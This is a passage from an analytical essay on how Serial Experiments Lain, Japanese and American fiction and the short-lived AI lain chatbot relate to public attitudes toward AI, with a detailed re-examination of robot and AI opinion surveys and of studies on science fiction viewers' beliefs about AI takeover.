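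Other harms are more familiar. Napier describes news broadcasts that arrive too early or too late, and broadcasters who have to warn viewers that the news may not be relevant. Nguyen describes how Alice sees someone die and her classmates tell her not to take it so seriously, because it was like a scene from a film. Lain's friends turn against her over a rumour, and then her family leaves. Liu thinks Eiri's side gave Lain these relationships so that it could control her by taking them away.

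### Alice's heartbeat

Alice finds Lain in her room among cables and machinery. Lain says that she is a program designed to break down the border, and that people no longer need bodies to live. Alice can't argue with her about protocols, but she thinks Lain is wrong. She puts Lain's hand on her own chest so that Lain can feel her heart pounding with fear.

This fails as a formal argument because Lain claims that a mind can exist without a body, and a heartbeat only shows that Alice's mind has one. Someone who believes in mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, could answer that the computer might also reproduce Alice's fear, including her racing pulse.

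The scene is a much better answer to the claim that bodies add nothing. Alice's heart speeds up whether she wants it to or not, and Lain learns about it by touch. Lain has spent weeks in a network where rumours pass for facts and other versions of herself do things she never did, and a pulse under her hand is much harder to fake. Prindle, a scholar, treats the whole series as a comparison of digital and analogue communication, and that distinction fits this scene. Online, Lain receives symbols that anyone could have sent, while Alice's heartbeat reaches her directly. Lain, the program who says bodies are unnecessary, also needs her own hand to feel it.

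The messages from the dead give Alice's view some support. When a user of the Wired asks Chisa what dying is like, she replies, as Nguyen quotes her, "It really hurts! :)". An anonymous message to Lain claims the opposite, and neither sender is neutral, so viewers have to decide whom to believe.

Eiri then appears and tells Lain that she needs debugging. According to Beneath the Tangles' *Serial Experiments Lain Revisited Episode 12* (2018), Lain answers that something must have existed before him and that he is only in charge for the time being. He loses his temper and makes himself a body so that he can hurt the two girls. Napier thinks Lain has caught him in a contradiction, because if bodies are unnecessary, he shouldn't need one. Eiri could reply that a mind can live without a body but needs one to attack people who have bodies, but he can't explain why a god would need a body to win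 an argument with two girls.

In the PlayStation game of *Lain*, Lain reaches the opposite answer to Alice's. The team planned the project first as a game, but the game came out in November 1998, two months after the series ended. It has the same heroine and themes but a different plot. Lain concludes that a person exists for as long as memory and consciousness do and that the body comes second. She makes a digital copy of herself and ends her physical life to join it. Ueda and the scriptwriter, Chiaki J. Konaka, worked on both versions, so Alice's answer is not the message of the whole project.

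### Three ways to read the merger

Napier's 2002 account is the most pessimistic of the well-known readings. She relates the series to Japan's long recession and to the Aum Shinrikyō cult, whose members, many of them young science and engineering graduates, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. In her view, these events left Japanese culture both suspicious and in awe of technology. In *Lain*, the result is a girl whose identity breaks down. Lain meets several versions of herself and cannot answer when somebody asks for her parents' birthdays. She defeats Eiri but still has to delete herself to save everyone else. As a comfort, she is told that something nobody remembers never happened. Napier finds this tragic and compares it to Japanese textbooks that leave out episodes of the Pacific War.

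Napier also takes the repeated images of Lain curled up among wires to suggest her "total takeover by the machine". She means the takeover of a person, not the loss of human control over the world. A fan at the Baltimore panel asked whether the same image, which appears in the closing credits, represented a trap, a womb or both. Ueda said the fan was more or less right, but that it was "not a trap at all". A producer's intention doesn't settle what an image means, but at least one of the makers saw something protective in this one.

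Posthumanists, who question whether there is a sharp boundary between people and their technology, have welcomed the merger that Napier fears. The short essay *A matter of leaving matter behind?* argues that the boundary needs no protection, because a human self separate from technology was always an illusion. It quotes Adèle-Elise Prévost, who wrote in 2008 that the merger could be the beginning of great things if people let identity take non-physical forms. Liu objects to the popular view that Lain chooses the real world over a fake internet. Liu argues that what people call the real world consists largely of social rules, which are just as artificial as the Wired.

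Much in the series supports this. Lain continues to exist after giving up her place in the physical world, and her supposedly real family turns out to be playing a role. Ueda was closer to this view than to Napier's. When someone in Baltimore asked whether he was scared that people might choose to live in a virtual world, he said it was "not really scary" for anyone confident of still being themselves, even with half their body mechanised.

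The plot makes the merger hard to defend, because the characters who want it are Eiri and the Knights, people die as it proceeds, and the ending reverses it. A posthumanist can reply that the harm came from Eiri's control of the merger rather than from the merger itself. That is a reasonable defence, but the series never shows a merger without his control, so viewers have to imagine the good version.

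Other scholars interpret the series through Japanese religion. Bela (2024), in *The Goddess of the Internet*, compares the Wired to the spirit realm of Shinto and Buddhism, which has no firm border with the human one. In this reading, the apparitions in the series are more a glimpse of something that was always there than a sign that reality is breaking down. Bela concedes that the series contains no straightforward references to either religion, but some production details fit the comparison. The character designer, Yoshitoshi ABe, told the Baltimore audience that the director put red patches in the shadows to show the Wired beneath the surface of the real world. Ueda told fans in an online chat, SCIFI's *Anime Chat with Lain Creators Ueda & ABe* (2000), that Lain's odd lock of hair is a superstitious protection against evil spirits entering through the ear.

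Nguyen goes further and imagines the Buddha as the architect of the network. In this reading, death in the Wired is a kind of rebirth, and information never completely disappears. Nguyen's best evidence is the last episode, where Alice half-recognises a girl she should have forgotten. Lain also tells Eiri that people only have substance in the memories of others, which resembles the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently. But Buddhism also teaches that nothing lasts, which is hard to reconcile with a network where information is never completely lost. Ueda says he has no practical experience of Buddhism, though he agreed that the ideas in *Lain* were very similar to it.

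The religious material can be read through more than one religion. Beneath the Tangles, a blog about anime from a Christian perspective, compares Eiri to Lucifer, a subordinate who wants to replace the real god. The comparison fits the confrontation in the twelfth episode at least as well as anything in Shinto. On either reading, the problem is an impostor who claims divine authority over the network, and contact between the two worlds need not be harmful in itself.

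### Who made Lain?

Eiri says he created Lain, but he also says he is god. Lain dismisses him as a stand-in, and the series never confirms his story. Viewers have explained her origin in quite different ways.

| Account | What Lain was before she had a body | Who gave her the body, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Eiri, in the series | Nothing, since he claims to have created her | Eiri, to remove the border |
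| SF Encyclopedia | The program that administers the Wired, which was becoming unstable | Tachibana, in the hope of stabilising her |
| Liu | The collective unconscious of humanity, older than the internet | Eiri and his fellow planners, to make her controllable |

Which account of Lain's origin a viewer accepts affects what the series has to do with AI. If Eiri made Lain, she is a machine that turns on its creator, and *Lain* is closer to the rebellion stories than it first appears. If SF Encyclopedia is right, her childhood was a safety measure, and a company tried to steady a powerful program by giving it a family and sending it to school. On Liu's account, nobody designed her mind, so she is hardly an AI in the usual sense, and a viewer might learn nothing from her about machines that people build.

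The makers kept parts of the series vague on purpose. In the online chat, Ueda said that the team had worked from an answer that was true for them but didn't expect the audience to share it. ABe added that Konaka had left mysteries open because answering them was not the point. In Baltimore, Ueda also left viewers to decide who employs Lain's false family.

Even her fate is uncertain. When someone at the panel asked where Lain goes after the reset, Ueda said that she had removed herself from reality altogether. Yet in the last scene Lain tells Alice, who has already walked away, that she will always be with her. If Lain is gone, the ending is a sacrifice, but if she stayed, an artificial being with enormous power is still present without anyone knowing.

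### From a late-night slot to an online following

*Lain* first aired in Tokyo at 1:15 in the morning. It won an Excellence Prize at the 1998 Japan Media Arts Festival, which praised its willingness to question the meaning of contemporary life. Pioneer released it on video in the United States from 1999. KTEH, a public television station in San Jose, showed it in 2001, and the cable channel TechTV followed in 2003. The American discs went out of print at the end of 2007, and another distributor, Funimation, brought the series back in 2012. None of these outlets could have given it an audience anywhere near as large as that of *The Matrix*.

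*Lain*'s fans were enthusiastic. The moderator of the 2000 chat reported hundreds of questions in about an hour. One participant asked Ueda about his remark that the series was a cultural war against American values, which he had also been asked about in Baltimore two days earlier. ABe found American fans more active than Japanese ones. A member of the Baltimore audience said that some university departments were already using *Lain* in teaching.

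Bela describes a cult following that has continued online ever since, although other science fiction anime are more popular. In a 2022 article on *Lain* memes, the magazine *Dazed* asked readers whether they were "Lainpilled", a word that takes its ending from the red pill in *The Matrix*. Fans made the PlayStation game playable in English in a web browser in 2021, and programmers finished reconstructing its source code in September 2026.

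The rights holder, NBCUniversal Entertainment Japan, has encouraged this kind of activity by allowing people living in Japan to make and publish their own works based on the series between 2019 and 2028. Under these rules, a group called Team MJM released *Signal*, an occult role-playing game for Windows and macOS, in May 2025. All this is good evidence that some people care a great deal about *Lain*, but we can infer little from it about what they believe about AI, especially from the memes, which people can share without having watched an episode.

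### Lain as a chatbot

In September 2023 Lain became an actual program that people could talk to, when the Tokyo company Anique launched a chatbot called AI lain under Ueda's supervision. According to Anime News Network's *AI Lain Unveils New Fan Experience* (2023), it ran on OpenAI's technology and drew on the original scripts and on recordings that the voice actress, Kaori Shimizu, had made in 1998. Shimizu gave permission and said that hearing an AI reproduce her old voice gave her goosebumps. The character spoke Japanese and English. At first she hid her face and gave short replies, but she showed more expressions and talked for longer as she got to know a user. Users could send ten messages free and had to pay for more.

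Anique's *AI lain (Closed)* describes the service as an experiment in which all participants would help Lain grow by teaching her. The service ended on 5 March 2024, after six months.

The design is true to the character, but it is an odd choice given the story. In the series, Lain's father offers her the Wired as company when he leaves her. AI lain also offered company, and she became friendlier the more someone talked to her, which gave people who enjoyed this a reason to pay for more. That doesn't make the service sinister, since a fan who wants to chat with a favourite character is in a very different position from a lonely child. But critics of AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, worry about a similar combination of growing intimacy and a paid subscription.

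The PlayStation game comes closer still to current products, which include chatbots that imitate dead relatives. In the game, Lain misses her dead father, so she rebuilds his voice and way of speaking with conversational AI software, gives the program the ability to recognise images and releases it onto the Wired to develop. But AI lain is the only well-documented recent case that connects the series with chatbots, and it was a product for fans rather than a contribution to public debate. Other people have probably mentioned Lain when discussing AI companions, but there is no good evidence that the series has influenced that discussion.

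No known survey measures how *Serial Experiments Lain* affected opinion about AI, and its fans' views are weak evidence of that effect. Ueda said in the SCIFI chat that most Lain fans, American and Japanese, were very serious. People that serious about a story set in a computer network may well have had strong views on technology before they saw it.

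## Does Japanese fiction teach coexistence and American fiction rebellion?

People have long claimed that Japanese fiction as a whole, not just *Serial Experiments Lain*, shapes what its audience expects from intelligent machines. In its strongest form, the claim is that friendly fictional robots, together with religious traditions in which objects can have spirits, lead people in Japan to expect coexistence, while Americans expect machines to revolt because they grew up with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

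### The argument for a Japanese difference

People who argue that Japanese fiction teaches coexistence usually start with Astro Boy, the robot hero of a comic Osamu Tezuka began in 1951. A scientist builds him to replace a lost son and then rejects him, but a kinder mentor helps him become a defender of justice. Many robot heroes followed. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) describes takeover stories as less common in Japan, where a good robot might fight a human villain or a bad robot. Someone raised on such stories has little reason to expect all machines to side against all humans.

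The religious half of the argument goes back at least to Yamamoto's 1983 essay on why the Japanese have no "allergy" to robots. He contrasted Genesis, where God makes man in his own image, with a neo-Confucian tradition that has no creator and no sharp division between mind and matter. A believer in Genesis might think that building a humanlike machine usurps God's role. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has suggested that robots, like people, could realise their Buddha-nature, and others argue from Shinto that if a stone can have a spirit, so can a robot. Kaplan added in 2004 that Westerners use machines to explain what humans are, such as the pump as a model for the heart, so each new thing a machine can do makes them feel less special. Frederik Schodt's *Inside the Robot Kingdom* (1988) and Timothy Hornyak's *Loving the Machine* (2006) introduced English-speaking readers to Japan's enthusiasm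 for robots.

Few Japanese people take Shinto literally, but a tradition can influence a culture long after most people stop believing in it. Still, *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) gives a reason to be careful about people's explanations of their own attitudes. Japanese researchers often told interviewers that the country accepted robots because of Shinto animism, yet none of them admitted to believing in it. Several robotics professors and students said that comic-book heroes had drawn them to the field as children, though some of their colleagues were sceptical. People who don't know where their attitudes come from may repeat the popular explanation.

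The Japanese fiction is also not clearly enough about coexistence to support the argument. In *Ironman*, a boy detective operates the robot by remote control, and in *Gundam*, the hero pilots his from inside. A viewer could enjoy both without forming any opinion about living alongside an artificial mind.

### Robot surveys from the 2000s

If the claim is right, Japanese people should feel better about robots than people elsewhere do. Bartneck and his colleagues tested this with the Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale, in which people rate 14 statements from 1 to 5. The statements cover interacting with robots, the influence of robots on society and robots that have emotions. Higher scores mean more negative attitudes.

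The 2005 study was small, with 53 Japanese participants, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. Their attitudes differed significantly by nationality only on the influence of robots on society, which worried the Japanese most.

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) extended the survey to 467 people from seven countries. About half came from universities and research institutes, and the rest from online communities for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The paper describes Americans as the least negative about robots and the Japanese as particularly concerned about robots with emotions, but its tests found no significant difference between Japan and the United States on any of the three subjects.

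The national averages also mix fans and other people in different proportions. Aibo fans made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one, and fans were much more positive. The paper has a table that separates the two groups, but its labels appear to be scrambled, because the figures don't average out to the paper's own national results. They do for all seven countries if the rows are regrouped by country and the two column headings swapped. The corrected figures for Japan and the United States are:

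| Average score (higher is more negative) | Japan, non-fans (54) | US, non-fans (22) | Japan, Aibo fans (81) | US, Aibo fans (37) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with robots | 2.04 | 1.45 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Influence on society | 3.17 | 2.40 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Robots with emotions | 3.09 | 3.38 | 2.67 | 2.41 |

Japanese and American Aibo fans had similar attitudes. Among non-fans, the Japanese were more negative on two of the three subjects, the opposite of what the claim implies. That group included only 22 Americans, so the exact gaps mean little. The results also don't confirm the 2005 finding, because the numbers of Japanese, Dutch and Chinese non-fans are so close to those in the earlier study that many may be the same people.

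MacDorman and his colleagues used a larger sample and a method that depends less on what people are willing to say. They recruited 479 staff at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Participants answered a questionnaire and took implicit association tests, which measure how quickly someone sorts words or pictures when two categories share a key. A person who links robots with weapons should respond faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons do.

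The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots, but their attitudes were similar to the Americans'. Because 95% of the Osaka sample was male, the fairest comparison is between men. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. On a scale from −5 to +5 measuring warmth towards robots, Japanese men averaged 0.94 and American men 0.42. In the implicit test, both groups associated humans with pleasant words more strongly than they did robots, by the same margin. Both groups associated robots with weapons more strongly than they did humans, and this link was stronger among the Americans.

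The Japanese men were a little warmer towards robots, but not by enough to support the idea of Japan as a robot-loving nation. The stronger link between robots and weapons might come from *The Terminator*, but MacDorman and colleagues point out that American robotics received more military funding, so Americans may have been thinking of real machines.

Another of their results, from a sample that was two-thirds American, suggests that fiction can make people feel better about robots. Participants who knew nothing about robots rated their warmth towards them at 1.53, compared with 0.45 among those who knew at least a little. The researchers suggest that people without experience were imagining the humanlike robots of popular culture, while experts were thinking of laboratory equipment.

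University staff may not resemble the rest of their country, and all of these studies are old. But a more recent thesis from Vienna, *Cultural Variations in Human-Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), compared Austria and Japan and also did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country. It did find a cultural difference in how people saw robots in service roles.

### What Japanese people now think of AI

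Newer surveys, which cover AI, support the claim more. The polling company Ipsos published a survey of 32 countries in June 2026. According to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026), 47% of people in Japan said products and services using AI excited them, and 31% said these made them anxious. Overall, Ipsos found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

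The 31% figure for anxiety is weak evidence that Japanese respondents are calm, because they may be reluctant to agree with statements in general. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) compared how often people in more than 30 countries agreed with eight statements about AI, on subjects including trust, excitement and nervousness. Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement throughout. More Japanese respondents reported excitement than anxiety, which is better evidence of calm because the same reluctance should lower both figures.

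The Stanford comparison also shows why an average for Asia is a poor guide to Japan. More than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, while Japan was at the opposite end on most questions.

Japan looks ambivalent when the question is worded differently. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they felt more concerned, more excited or equally both about the growing use of AI in daily life. In Japan, 55% chose "equally", according to New Space Economy, a website that summarised the results. The figure was 53% in Germany and 61% in South Korea. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, so Japan does look less worried than the United States.

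But the countries with the least concern don't fit the religious explanation. Only 16% of South Koreans, 19% of Indians and 21% of Israelis were mainly concerned. If the biblical ban on idols and the story of Genesis made people uneasy about intelligent machines, Israel should be among the most concerned countries. A defender could reasonably answer that the ban applies to machines in human form and that most AI has no body. But then Japan's enthusiasm for AI isn't evidence for the religious explanation either.

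These polls test the claim only indirectly, because none of them measures whether people expect coexistence or revolt. Someone can be excited about an AI translator and still expect machines to take over eventually.

### Two works on the wrong side of the line

*The Matrix* and *Serial Experiments Lain* fit poorly into a contrast between Japanese coexistence and American rebellion. The American films move from war to a truce, and some machines later live with humans. The Japanese series is full of suicide, madness and false identities, and its heroine can protect people only by making them forget her.

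*The Matrix* also drew heavily on anime. One of its models was *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), a Japanese film in which a cyborg police officer merges with an AI. The Wachowskis then hired mostly Japanese directors for *The Animatrix*, which puts much of the blame for the war with the machines on humans. The 2005 study by Bartneck and colleagues cites *The Animatrix* as one of its two examples of the Western takeover story, but the anthology is at least as good an example of Americans and Japanese making a story together.

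Two works can't show what is typical of either country, and proponents of the contrast never claimed that every Japanese story was cheerful. A count of films would be better evidence. Maynard found a low share of dystopias among American films, but that figure doesn't help here because it leaves out films in which AI defeats humanity.

A more serious problem for the claim is that the two countries exchange stories. Japanese audiences watched *The Matrix* too, and Americans have watched *Astro Boy* on television since the 1960s. The claim holds only if people in each country have grown up with substantially different fiction, and this has become less true with every decade.

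### Ueda's cultural war

Yasuyuki Ueda, the producer of *Lain*, wanted Japanese and American audiences to differ. In October 1999 the American magazine *Animerica* asked him how he thought Americans would react to the series. He answered, "They won't understand this. I don't want them to understand this." He called the work "a sort of cultural war against American culture" and against the American values that Japan had adopted after the Second World War.

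*Animerica* introduced its interview with Ueda by reporting that he considered *Lain* an attack on American values. The *Serial Experiments Lain* wiki page *Ueda Yasuyuki* objects that he made the remark only when asked about American viewers. When the magazine asked what the series was about, he described an experiment on the relationship between one individual and the masses, and said its message was "Things are simple". The correction is fair, though Ueda did call the work itself a kind of cultural war.

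He softened the remark when fans asked about it the following summer. According to Eng's transcript of the Baltimore convention, he said that American culture had helped make him who he was, but that he was bothered by a communication barrier that kept the two countries away from certain subjects. He added that his grandparents had died in the atomic bombing but that he felt no hatred. In the SCIFI chat two days later, he said that he had wanted a cultural war but that there was none in the work. He listed American blues among his influences and said that nobody of his generation in Japan had escaped American culture.

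He was disappointed that American viewers understood the series much as Japanese viewers did. He had built it on values he considered distinctly Japanese, hoping that Americans would interpret it differently and that the disagreement would get the two cultures talking. He explained this to the website Anime Jump, and Anime News Network's *Anime Interviews Online* (2000) announced the interview that August.

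Ueda expected a cultural difference and had good reason to notice one, so his disappointment is some evidence against it. But he was judging from the Americans he had met or heard from, and he said in the chat that he had never visited an American website about *Lain*. Americans who sought out a little-known Japanese series in 2000 were also probably not typical of their country. His experience suggests that serious fans from different cultures can share an interpretation, but it isn't evidence of whether the general public would.

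His war had little to do with machines. When he described what made *Lain* different, he talked about values and social rules. He came closest to the usual contrast between the two countries when he praised the opening song's lyrics for being grey, unlike typical Western lyrics, which he considered black and white. The song is by a British band with a half-Japanese singer.

### Separating fiction from ageing and industry

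Many scholars still find national differences in how people think about AI, though rarely a simple divide between East and West. Cave and Dihal's collection *Imagining AI* (2023) covers countries one by one. In a chapter on Chinese philosophy, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions treat humans as less central to the world, which gives people less reason to see intelligent machines as rivals. Katsuno and White write about Japanese engineers who try to build robots with "heart". These differences in ideas and design could exist even if the average Japanese person likes robots no more than the average American does.

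The harder question is how much of any difference comes from fiction. MacDorman and colleagues list several practical reasons for Japan to welcome robots:

- **Jobs.** By 2000, Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States, but companies that installed them tended to retrain workers instead of dismissing them.
- **Ageing.** The population was growing older, the birth rate was low, and some planners preferred care robots to large numbers of foreign care workers.
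- **Expertise.** Nearly two-thirds of Japanese bachelor's degrees were in science and engineering, compared with about a third of American ones. Once the country had trained many robotics engineers, they looked for new uses for their skills.

Excitement about AI also seems tied to people's economic outlook, Ipsos reports in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on its 2025 survey of 30 countries. Someone who expects AI to bring growth, or to look after an elderly parent, can welcome it without having read stories about friendly robots.

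Germany is a rough comparison for Japan, because it also has an ageing population and a strong manufacturing industry but has no equivalent of Astro Boy. Its answers to Pew's question were close to Japan's. In the corrected figures from the 2007 robot survey, German non-fans scored 3.25 on the influence of robots on society, close to the Japanese score of 3.17. The Germans were less uneasy than the Japanese about robots with emotions, the subject on which Astro Boy should have reassured the Japanese most. Two countries are too few to be conclusive, but we would expect these results if industry and demography shaped attitudes more than comics did.

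Industry and fiction still shouldn't be treated as entirely separate causes. If the professors who credited their careers to robot comics were right, fiction helped produce the engineers who helped build the industry. Adjusting for the number of robots in each country would then remove part of fiction's effect along with industry's. Comparing people within one country avoids much of this problem, because fans of robot stories and their neighbours share a government and a job market.

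## What surveys find about viewers of science fiction

Surveys that compare people within one country give little reason to think that watching science fiction makes someone expect a machine takeover. In several of them, regular viewers are keener on new technology than other people are. The best evidence about *The Matrix* itself comes from *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 1,222 US residents in the spring of 2020, using quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. The survey took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so few of these people had ever talked to a capable AI system.

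### Few people found *The Matrix* realistic

Nader and colleagues listed 15 films, series and games and asked whether the portrayal of AI in each was realistic and whether it was positive. These are the results for *The Matrix* and five other titles, leaving out people who weren't sure:

| Title | Realistic | Unrealistic | Positive | Negative | A mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Mirror* | 56.9% | 28.5% | 26.4% | 26.0% | 40.2% |
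| *Her* | 54.2% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 14.3% | 45.1% |
| *Terminator* films | 35.1% | 48.5% | 16.1% | 34.7% | 39.8% |
| *Star Wars* | 33.3% | 52.0% | 32.9% | 4.9% | 51.4% |
| *The Matrix* | 29.3% | 51.3% | 18.2% | 24.6% | 44.4% |
| *Men in Black* | 29.3% | 53.2% | 27.5% | 10.3% | 51.1% |

*The Matrix* tied with *Men in Black*, a comedy about aliens, for the smallest share of "realistic" answers. It is hard to know what people meant by "realistic", since a viewer could reject the idea of humans as batteries and still expect machines to take over in some other way.

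Only a quarter of respondents thought *The Matrix* portrayed AI negatively, which is surprising for a story in which machines farm people. Some may have been thinking of the sequels, which include sympathetic programs and a truce between humans and machines. Others may have taken "positive" to mean well made. Nader and colleagues don't report which films each respondent had seen, so some may also have rated the film without watching it.

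One survey paper suggests that people find a story more realistic when it shows both good and bad sides of AI, as *Black Mirror* and *Her* do. Its figures don't support this very well. Of the 15 titles, *Star Wars* and *Men in Black* received the most "mix of both" answers and also the most "unrealistic" answers.

The list included neither *Serial Experiments Lain* nor any other Japanese work, so the survey provides no evidence about how people see *Lain*.

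Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin and showed them clips from films including *Terminator 2*. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person expected a system that, unlike those in the films, is brilliant in one way and stupid in another, and destroys the world by accident while optimising some product. Another said AI wouldn't cause a doomsday but someone might use it to cause one, which is closer to Eiri's plan in *Lain* than to a machine rebellion. These groups were not representative, but they show that people can discuss a different danger after watching clips from a takeover film.

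### Who thought AI could take over the world?

The survey also listed things AI might be able to do, and respondents could tick as many as they liked. "Take over the world" was ticked by 228 people (19% of the sample), compared with 624 for "replace human jobs" and 532 for "run surveillance on people". An empty box is weak evidence of disagreement, because some people tick only the first few things that seem right.

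The 560 people who named entertainment as a source of information about AI were not significantly more likely than the rest to tick the box for takeover. If films teach people to expect a takeover, this group should have ticked it more often. They were more likely to tick jobs and surveillance, with odds about 1.4 times as high, and people who named the news as a source showed much the same pattern. This may be because people who tick many sources also tick many abilities, which would make the lack of a significant difference for takeover more striking.

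Nader and colleagues did report a link between takeover and a different question, whether entertainment media represent AI realistically. According to the paper, people who said yes were 1.3 times more likely to believe that AI could take over the world, with a p-value of .005. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real link, so a value this low would normally count as good evidence. The paper gives the four numbers behind the claim:

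| | Entertainment is realistic | Entertainment is not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked "take over the world" | 108 | 33 |
| Did not tick it | 347 | 142 |

The 1.3 is an odds ratio. Among people who found entertainment realistic, the odds of ticking the box were 108 to 347, or 0.31. Among those who didn't, they were 33 to 142, or 0.23. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio:

(108 × 142) / (33 × 347) = 15,336 / 11,451 ≈ 1.34

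In the first group, 23.7% ticked the box, compared with 18.9% in the second, so the first group was about 1.26 times as likely to tick it. The odds ratio is larger because a ratio of odds is further from 1 than the matching ratio of probabilities.

The arithmetic is right, but the p-value doesn't match it. A standard chi-square test on these four numbers gives a p-value of about .19, so a gap this large would turn up in roughly one sample in five even if the two beliefs were unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.87 to 2.07, so the data are compatible with no link or with a fairly strong one.

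The four numbers cover only 630 people, which suggests a possible explanation. If all 1,222 answered, the other 592 must have been undecided about whether entertainment is realistic, and perhaps the researchers included them in the test. Subtracting the published cells from the survey's totals shows what the undecided ticked:

| Said that AI can | Realistic (455) | Not realistic (175) | Undecided (592) |
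|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the world | 23.7% | 18.9% | 14.7% |
| Replace human jobs | 54.3% | 68.6% | 43.4% |
| Run surveillance on people | 45.5% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

Comparing all three groups on takeover gives a p-value of about .001, which is significant but doesn't match the published .005. For surveillance, the same method gives about one in a million, compared with the published .003. Using only the four cells gives about .002, which is much closer. Including the undecided therefore doesn't explain the published figure for takeover, which may be a misprint or the result of some other test.

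They would not support the claim in any case. The three-way result is significant mainly because so few undecided people ticked the takeover box. Undecided people also ticked the fewest boxes on jobs and surveillance, and many of them may have had little to say about AI. The survey does not establish any difference in takeover belief between people who find entertainment realistic and people who don't, which is the comparison that matters.

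The paper's abstract is also easy to misread. People who find entertainment realistic ticked jobs and surveillance less often than people who find it unrealistic, but 54% of them still ticked jobs, compared with 24% who ticked takeover. The abstract describes them as more likely to see AI as an emotional partner or an "apocalyptic robot" than to imagine it taking jobs or spying on people, which is wrong if taken literally.

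Two other links in the same data are much stronger. Leaving out neutral answers, 42% of those who found entertainment realistic thought they could have an emotional relationship with an AI, compared with 15% of those who didn't. They were also more likely to be optimistic about the future of AI (83% compared with 64%). Even these links are weak evidence that films influence viewers, because someone who already likes the idea of an AI companion will probably find *Her* more believable.

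### Do science fiction viewers support AI?

Nader and colleagues did not ask how much science fiction people watched, but a second survey from 2020 did. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports on this survey, which 1,936 US adults answered in March 2020. Of these, 1,205 answered again that autumn.

Brewer and colleagues found no significant link between watching science fiction and supporting AI after adjusting for age, gender, education, income, politics, interest in technology news and other factors. Watching it also didn't predict whether a person's support would rise or fall over the next six months. Before the adjustments, 67% of frequent viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch any, according to UDaily's *Artificial intelligence*, a news article from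 the University of Delaware.

If the films created viewers' interest in technology news, adjusting for that interest may hide part of the films' effect. Still, the result is not evidence that science fiction as a whole turns its audience against AI.

The researchers found that the link between watching science fiction and support, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, depended on viewers' other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, predicted support in the autumn was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among those who rarely or never followed such news, the two groups had nearly the same score. Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Predicted support was 2.65 among science fiction fans who rarely discussed technology with friends and family, and 1.77 among those who discussed it nearly every day.

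Including these gaps in the model explained less than one percentage point more of the variation in people's attitudes, even though the gaps look large. Many keen viewers will also read and talk about technology. Among people who do both nearly every day, the published coefficients imply that a science fiction fan would score only about 0.2 points lower than a non-viewer. Because there are so many possible combinations to test, these patterns need to appear in another survey before anyone relies on them.

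Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About one in ten mentioned science fiction. The most common examples were *The Terminator* or Skynet, named by 35 people, and *I, Robot*, named by 15. Despite its box office success, *The Matrix* was not among the top five examples, the last of which had only five mentions.

Only 56 people, or 3%, mentioned AI taking over or ending the world unprompted, whereas 19% ticked a takeover box in the survey by Nader and colleagues in the same season. The questions were different, and some of those who answered "Skynet" may have meant the same thing. Even so, the belief evidently doesn't come readily to mind for most of the people who would select it from a list.

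The open-ended answers are also the most direct test of whether viewers pick up the genre's fears. People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. Those who mentioned a science fiction story were no less supportive of AI than others.

A newer survey is closer to the themes of *Lain*. For *Science fiction, science news, and attitudes toward speculative technologies*, Brewer and Cuddy asked 1,015 US adults in February 2024 whether they supported developing technology to upload human minds to a computer, which is roughly what Eiri does to himself. Average support was 1.72 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly below the midpoint. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive, even after adjustment for age, education, religion, politics and attention to science news. The most frequent viewers scored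 about 0.9 points higher than the least frequent.

Regular viewers were not significantly more likely to think that anyone would succeed in developing mind uploading, so the link between viewing and support isn't just due to viewers having a more futuristic picture of the world. Brewer and Cuddy also asked regular viewers how absorbed they felt in science fiction. Those who felt more absorbed tended to think mind uploading was more likely, but absorption did not explain why viewers supported it. This is slight evidence against the idea that stories persuade people mainly by absorbing them, although general absorption in the genre is a crude measure of how someone responded to any one story.

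The researchers asked about science fiction as a whole, so the result is not specific to *Lain*. American viewers are much more likely to have met mind uploading in *Black Mirror*. In one episode, "San Junipero", two lovers live on together in a simulation after they die, while in another, people keep copied minds as slaves. A devoted *Lain* fan who remembers Alice's heartbeat might well oppose uploading. The researchers also surveyed people only once, so the result may reflect people who already wanted to live in a computer being drawn to science fiction.

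Bingaman and Tellesen (2025), in *The Future of Farming*, surveyed 601 Californians and similarly found that those who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of using AI in agriculture. Few people fear a takeover by farm software, so this may reflect a general liking for technology among the genre's fans.

### How frightening stories can go with support

Selection is the simplest explanation. People who like technology watch films about it, including films in which it wipes out humanity, and the adjustments in these surveys only partly correct for this.

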